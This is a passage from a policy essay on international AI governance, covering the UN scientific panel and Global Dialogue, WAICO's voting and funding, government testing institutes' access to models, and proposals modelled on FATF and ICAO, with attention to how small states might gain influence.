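Companies have not always asked for less oversight. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, Anthropic's Jack Clark argued that the companies could not be trusted to guarantee their systems' safety (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). Stigler's theory would explain requests for more oversight by saying that rules harm smaller rivals. If a compulsory test costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on the test, while one with $50 million spends 40%.

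That is a reason to design the test carefully, perhaps by exempting developers of weaker models, rather than reject it. A rule can help large companies and still protect the public, as air safety rules do when they keep out badly funded airlines.

Companies' expertise is a reason to consult them, but it doesn't show that they should choose the agenda or approve the conclusions. An engineer can give evidence to a committee without sitting on it. Companies also disagree with one another, as Delangue and Amodei did over how much to emphasise catastrophic risks, so a body that listened to only one company would get a partial view even of the industry.

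### Safeguards that have worked elsewhere

The best evidence concerns who pays a company's auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

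An AI agency could use the same method by charging developers a fee and choosing the testers itself. It would need several qualified teams to choose from, and few exist today. Testers may also hope to work for the companies they test, and random assignment wouldn't prevent that.

Funding someone to argue for the public has helped too. Many American states have an office that represents households when regulators set electricity prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators in those states allowed electricity companies lower returns, though states that created such offices may have favoured consumers already, which could explain part of the difference. The EU helps pay for consumer groups and trade unions to take part in writing standards, but national standards bodies cast the votes.

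The ITU could adopt both ideas cheaply by paying for independent experts from Africa and elsewhere to attend the Commission's meetings, and by publishing the Commission's drafts with each company's comments. Outsiders could then check whether a recommendation had changed after Nvidia or Microsoft objected. The published comments would not cover private conversations, but they would provide some of the evidence needed for the strict test.

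Chatham House suggests CERN's structure as another protection, since one company would find it harder to win over many governments with equal votes than a single government. This works best against a company seeking a favourable decision. Where decisions need unanimous consent, the company's home government can still block a report the company doesn't want.

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery uses a rule called consensus minus one, which stops the country under review from vetoing its own assessment. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, its largest defence company. The group severely criticised Britain two years later, and Parliament passed a stricter bribery law in 2010. The group could not make Britain reopen the case, and Britain had other reasons to reform its law. If a multinational AI agency adopted the same rule, the United States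 could not by itself suppress a report on an American company, but it could still refuse to give the agency's testers access to the company's model.

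## Who holds influence in the AI bodies set up so far

The EU can demand access to AI models sold in its market, but as of December 2026 no wider international body could do the same. Governments have created a scientific panel and a yearly discussion at the United Nations, a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, and a network of institutes that test models. In the bodies that hold votes, small and large states have equal votes, but these mostly concern reports, training programmes and procedure. A few companies and their home governments still control the most capable models.

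### A panel that Washington voted against

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts write an annual assessment. At the Dialogue, governments meet companies, researchers and campaigners once a year.

Governments settled the rules for choosing experts for the UN's AI panel mostly in private. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that in eight months of negotiations, governments invited civil society, universities and industry only twice, for a couple of hours each time. Iran wanted the selection of experts to stay "firmly under the authority of Member States", and other governments quietly agreed.

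Under the resulting compromise, the Secretary-General invites nominations and proposes a list balanced by region and sex, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two experts may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China together can hold at most four of the 40 seats, a far smaller share than they have of the world's computing power.

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the proposed list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States, the leading AI state, in voting against it. The panel began work despite US opposition.

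The United States gave up little by losing, because the panel can't require anything from American companies and learns about an unreleased model only what the developer chooses to disclose. The panel's co-chairs also declined to recommend policies in the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This probably gives governments less reason to try to influence the panel, but it also leaves small states to work out for themselves what to do about the findings.

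Funding may be a greater risk to the panel's independence than voting. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that the UN office supporting both bodies will apparently depend on voluntary funding, including from technology firms. A company that disliked one report could give less the next year. The resolution contains promises of transparency and no conflicts of interest, but outsiders could check whether they are kept only if the office published each donor's name and the amount it gave.

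### What the Dialogue can discuss

Both UN bodies have to leave out military AI, which is hard to separate from non-military AI. A model such as Mythos 5, which finds weaknesses in software, can help a hospital repair its systems or help an army break into them. Estonia could ask the Dialogue to discuss the repairs, but it is unclear how much the Dialogue could say about the attacks. Even so, Secretary-General António Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech in July 2026.

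Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired that first session in Geneva, and small states may have influenced its priorities too. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with things like skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. Most UN members have little AI industry, so the ranking probably reflects what their ministries want. It may also reflect what they think they can get, since they are more likely to obtain training than a say over an American company's next model.

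The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue makes no binding decisions, so the United States didn't need to block anything. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Chatham House warned that travel costs and visas could exclude some participants from meetings in Geneva and New York. American officials will issue the visas for the New York session.

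Compared with having no shared body, the panel and the Dialogue give small states a common set of findings and a place to question the companies, but no control over frontier models.

### Equal votes in Shanghai

The treaty for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) includes voting rules but was not yet in force in early November 2026. Twenty-nine states signed it in July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures by the end of the month, from Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

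Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has examined the treaty article by article. A Council of the member states makes the decisions. Members first seek consensus. If they fail, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. Each state has one vote regardless of how much money it contributes, so China has one vote in 38.

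If all 38 states joined, attended and voted, a proposal would need 26 votes, so any 13 states could block it. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of the 38, and 13 of those are African. In theory, the African states could defeat a Chinese proposal on their own.

The position could be very different at the start, because the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, before any other signatory had ratified, so two more would bring it into force. With three members, two make a quorum. One vote in favour could then carry a decision, as Magliveras warns, but only if the other state abstained, since one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds. For the same reason, if a bare quorum of the original 29 signatories attended and all of them voted, a decision would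 need 14 votes, not the 13 he gives.

The first few members' decisions may matter more than the voting rules. WAICO's Council adopts the financial rules and sets each member's dues, and it will presumably write its own rules of procedure. If Laos and Belarus were the next to ratify, three governments could make these decisions for the other 35. States that joined later would probably need two-thirds of the votes to change them. Similarly, in Intelsat, COMSAT ordered the first satellite before its partners had signed anything. A small state that wants influence in WAICO therefore has reason to ratify early.

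### Who will pay for WAICO

WAICO can't adopt a regular budget until its Council meets, so nobody yet knows how much China will pay. The treaty bases dues on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay.

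Companies and individuals can contribute too, if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. Suppose members paid $10 million a year in dues, including $4 million from China. If Chinese technology companies gave another $10 million, Chinese sources would provide 70% of the money, although China would still have one vote. The other members could reject the gift, but they would lose half the budget.

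China also has the advantage of hosting WAICO, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. In August, SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. If the secretariat relied heavily on Chinese staff, they could write most of the papers that the Council votes on.

### What WAICO offers its members

The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it the tasks of matching members' needs with suppliers, building skills, aligning rules and technical standards, and encouraging shared work on openly published software. None of the functions Magliveras lists would give a member the right to use a particular model, inspect one or delay its release. Alibaba and DeepSeek, like OpenAI, could release a dangerous model without WAICO's approval.

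The most specific offers so far have come from China itself. In July Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also promised cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Even if WAICO's 37 other members received every training place, each would get about 27 a year. Because these are Chinese promises, the Chinese government can decide who benefits without asking the Council.

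China has also helped poorer countries by letting its companies publish their models. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought these releases had done more to build capacity abroad than China's diplomatic commitments had. But WAICO membership adds little to this access, the most secure that China offers, because a hospital in Portugal, which has not joined, can download the models as freely as one in Kenya.

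Some of the same participants dismissed WAICO as mainly for show, saying it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African membership is wrong, since *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts ten African states among the first 29 signatories.

Members and their supporters describe their hopes for WAICO in broad terms. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) argues that WAICO can help produce balanced rules that also serve countries still building their digital capacity. The RCC is a communications body for post-Soviet states, and six of its members signed the treaty.

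SESEC asks whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. Adopting those standards wouldn't in itself be capture, and there can be no record of repeated pressure from Beijing until the Council has met.

### Joining more than one group

Small states can have more than one patron. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO treaty three weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supplies of chips, AI and minerals. Pax Silica began with a non-binding declaration in December 2025 and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Kazakhstan can therefore ask each side to improve on the other's offer, as long as neither makes it choose between them.

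Pax Silica has published even less about who decides what. Several participants in the July discussion pointed out that it had no public framework or roadmap and questioned what it had to offer. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, many of its signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, which signing the declaration had evidently not given them. The US State Department was offering three grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama.

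### Who gets to test the models

The international network of government AI testing institutes works more directly with the technology. Ten members founded it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. The institutes compare methods and sometimes run tests together, so that a test result means the same thing in each member's jurisdiction.

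The institutes' first joint test used Llama 3.1, which they could all examine without asking permission because Meta had published its weights. To examine an unreleased model, each institute has to reach its own agreement with the developer. The network was set up for cooperation between institutes, and joining it doesn't entitle Kenya to the same access as the American institute.

By May 2026, the American institute had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order in June added a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. Britain's institute has good access for a foreign one, but that access depends on American consent, as the White House showed in September when it asked companies to hold back their next models.

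Kenya has neither a frontier developer nor a large market to bargain with. Through the network, its testers can learn methods that would take years to develop alone, and apply them to any model the public can download or pay to use. But if an American tester found a serious flaw in an unreleased model, US officials would decide whether to tell Kenya. A rule requiring members to share serious findings would help Kenya more than an extra vote on the network's programme.

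The EU doesn't rely on the network for access to models, because it can fine a developer that sells in Europe and refuses to cooperate. This suggests that a coalition of other countries could get access the same way. The African Union could give its members a similar right, though a company might leave several small markets rather than let their officials examine its model.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

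Several of these governments now want something stronger. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal for control of frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories that day. They represent 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Newspapers gave different numbers of supporters, partly because the appeal stayed open for others to sign, and later counts exceed 30.

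The signatories ask companies to accept compulsory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to ensure that every region has scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems pass certain thresholds.

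The first request would have the greatest effect on frontier models, but the signatories can't carry it out alone. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea did not sign in September. Germany and the Netherlands did, but their leaders did not threaten to withhold chipmaking supplies.

The call leaves open who would control the new institution. It has no voting rule, budget or list of founding powers, and a promise to "explore" doesn't commit anyone to a result. That vagueness probably made it easier for states as different as Iceland, Bahrain and South Africa to sign. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also belong to WAICO, which suggests they don't see membership there as a substitute for checks on frontier models.

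The leading states will probably want privileges in return for joining, as leading states did at the IAEA, so the signatories should start negotiating the voting rules now.

### Trager's standards organisation

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in December that a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI is unlikely for now (Trager, 2026). He suggests a standards organisation that governments could found within months through a declaration by their leaders or ministers.

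The organisation's members would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. The standards might ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks, or require companies to accept outside evaluation. The organisation would check whether each country had the right laws, certify those that did and name those that didn't. It would not send inspectors to companies, but it could collect data from the companies that supply computing power to developers.

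Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. Trager points out that if a country didn't meet them, the Netherlands could refuse to ship it lithography machines, Germany could withhold optical equipment and South Korea could stop selling it memory chips. He thinks the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

This proposal would give some smaller states more influence over frontier models than any other body or proposal considered here. A Dutch vote on testing standards would matter in California if ignoring the standards meant losing access to Dutch machines. But Malawi has nothing similar to withhold, and it might need to pass a new AI law to keep buying foreign models.

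### Finance and aviation

Trager draws on bodies that set rules for finance, aviation and shipping. He gives the most detail on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The FATF treats smaller states very differently than the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does.

| | FATF | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A paragraph in a G7 declaration in 1989 | A treaty that more than 50 states negotiated in 1944 |
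| Members | 40 | 193 |
| Who adopts the rules | The members, by consensus | A Council of 36 states, by two-thirds; all members elect the Council |
| Who is expected to follow them | About 200 jurisdictions | Its members, which can declare exceptions |
| What happens to a state that fails | FATF puts it on a public list, and banks may avoid it | Individual governments may ban its airlines |

FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, but roughly four-fifths of the jurisdictions that follow its standards are still not members. They take part through regional groups, whose representatives can attend FATF's meetings but can't block decisions as members can. All 15 jurisdictions on FATF's first list of uncooperative jurisdictions, published in 2000, were non-members, including Nauru, Panama and Russia.

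These outsiders are in the position Gruber describes. Panama never agreed to the rules and would have preferred to keep its banks as they were, but it changed its laws because it needed access to the dollar. This influence is unequal by design, but it is capture only if the members use the lists for something other than stopping illegal money.

FATF has listed some of its own members too. Iceland spent a year on the milder "grey list" from 2019, and South Africa was on it from 2023 to 2025. The United States has never been on either list, although FATF's assessors gave it their lowest rating in 2016 for its rules on identifying who really owns a company. That alone doesn't prove favouritism, because the assessors rated other parts of the American system highly. Still, an international bank would lose far more business by avoiding the United States than by avoiding Iceland, so much that it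 couldn't realistically do so.

ICAO gives small states more protection. Its Council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, but a majority of all member states can block it by registering their disapproval. A state that can't follow a standard can say so and remain a member. Large states can also lose elections to the Council, as Russia did in 2022 after its invasion of Ukraine.

ICAO's equal votes also have limits. ICAO sets standards for aircraft, but the manufacturer's home government certifies each new design. The US regulator missed the flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX, and Ethiopia's vote at ICAO did not protect the passengers who died when one crashed there. A similar AI agency could let Ethiopia vote on how governments should test models but still leave the testing of American models to the US government.

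ICAO is also slow, usually taking about two years to produce a new standard. FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trager wants similar speed for AI, and his plan for a quick founding declaration is closer to FATF's approach than to ICAO's. Under that plan, most countries would follow rules that others had written. He could reduce this problem by letting every country that has to follow a standard vote on whether to reject it, as ICAO does.

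### Would it list the United States?

Trager's organisation would face its hardest decision if a leading state failed the test. If its members required governments to make outside evaluation of frontier models compulsory, the organisation would have to put the United States on its list unless Congress or the president changed American policy. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers choose whether to give the government early access, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

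The Netherlands would then have to stop selling machines for use in American chip factories. ASML needs American parts to build those machines, so the US government could retaliate within days. South Korea would risk its alliance with the United States, its largest military ally. The members might find it easier to weaken the standard until American law met it. If they did this repeatedly, it would be capture, even though they had agreed to each change.

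The threat could work better before anyone carries it out. If the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea acted together, American companies would have reason to lobby for a testing law to avoid the dispute. The United States would also be more likely to accept standards it had helped write. Smaller members might then get weaker rules than they wanted, but the rules would apply in California, where they have none now.

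### The case for starting with evidence and norms

Defenders of the UN bodies think they shouldn't be judged by powers they were never meant to have. Chatham House calls the bodies mostly powerless but argues that norms can be powerful without being binding and that imperfect cooperation is better than none. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report saw the Geneva meeting as the Global South's first real opportunity to influence AI governance. Defenders also argue that governments have to agree on the risks before they can agree on rules, and that a body that demanded binding powers at once would have had few members.

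FATF's history offers some support. Its first recommendations, published in 1990, were nonbinding, but ten years later it was naming governments that ignored them. Governments acted on climate science even faster at first, signing a treaty in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first assessment, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

But FATF's norms became binding in practice because the richest financial powers wanted them to, and the first states penalized were small. Rules for frontier AI would have to restrain the leading states themselves. The US government has resisted such restraints, so more evidence may not persuade it.

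There is also less time to act. The UN panel reports that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. If that pace continued for the panel's three-year term, the tasks would become about 35 to 500 times as large. The panel warns that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

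A smaller state can still use shared evidence without waiting for the United States or China. Kenya's health ministry could take the panel's findings on how AI systems fail, have its own testers check a model for those failures, and write the results into a hospital contract. The company could refuse, but it would lose the sale, and it would find refusing harder if a dozen African governments asked for the same tests.
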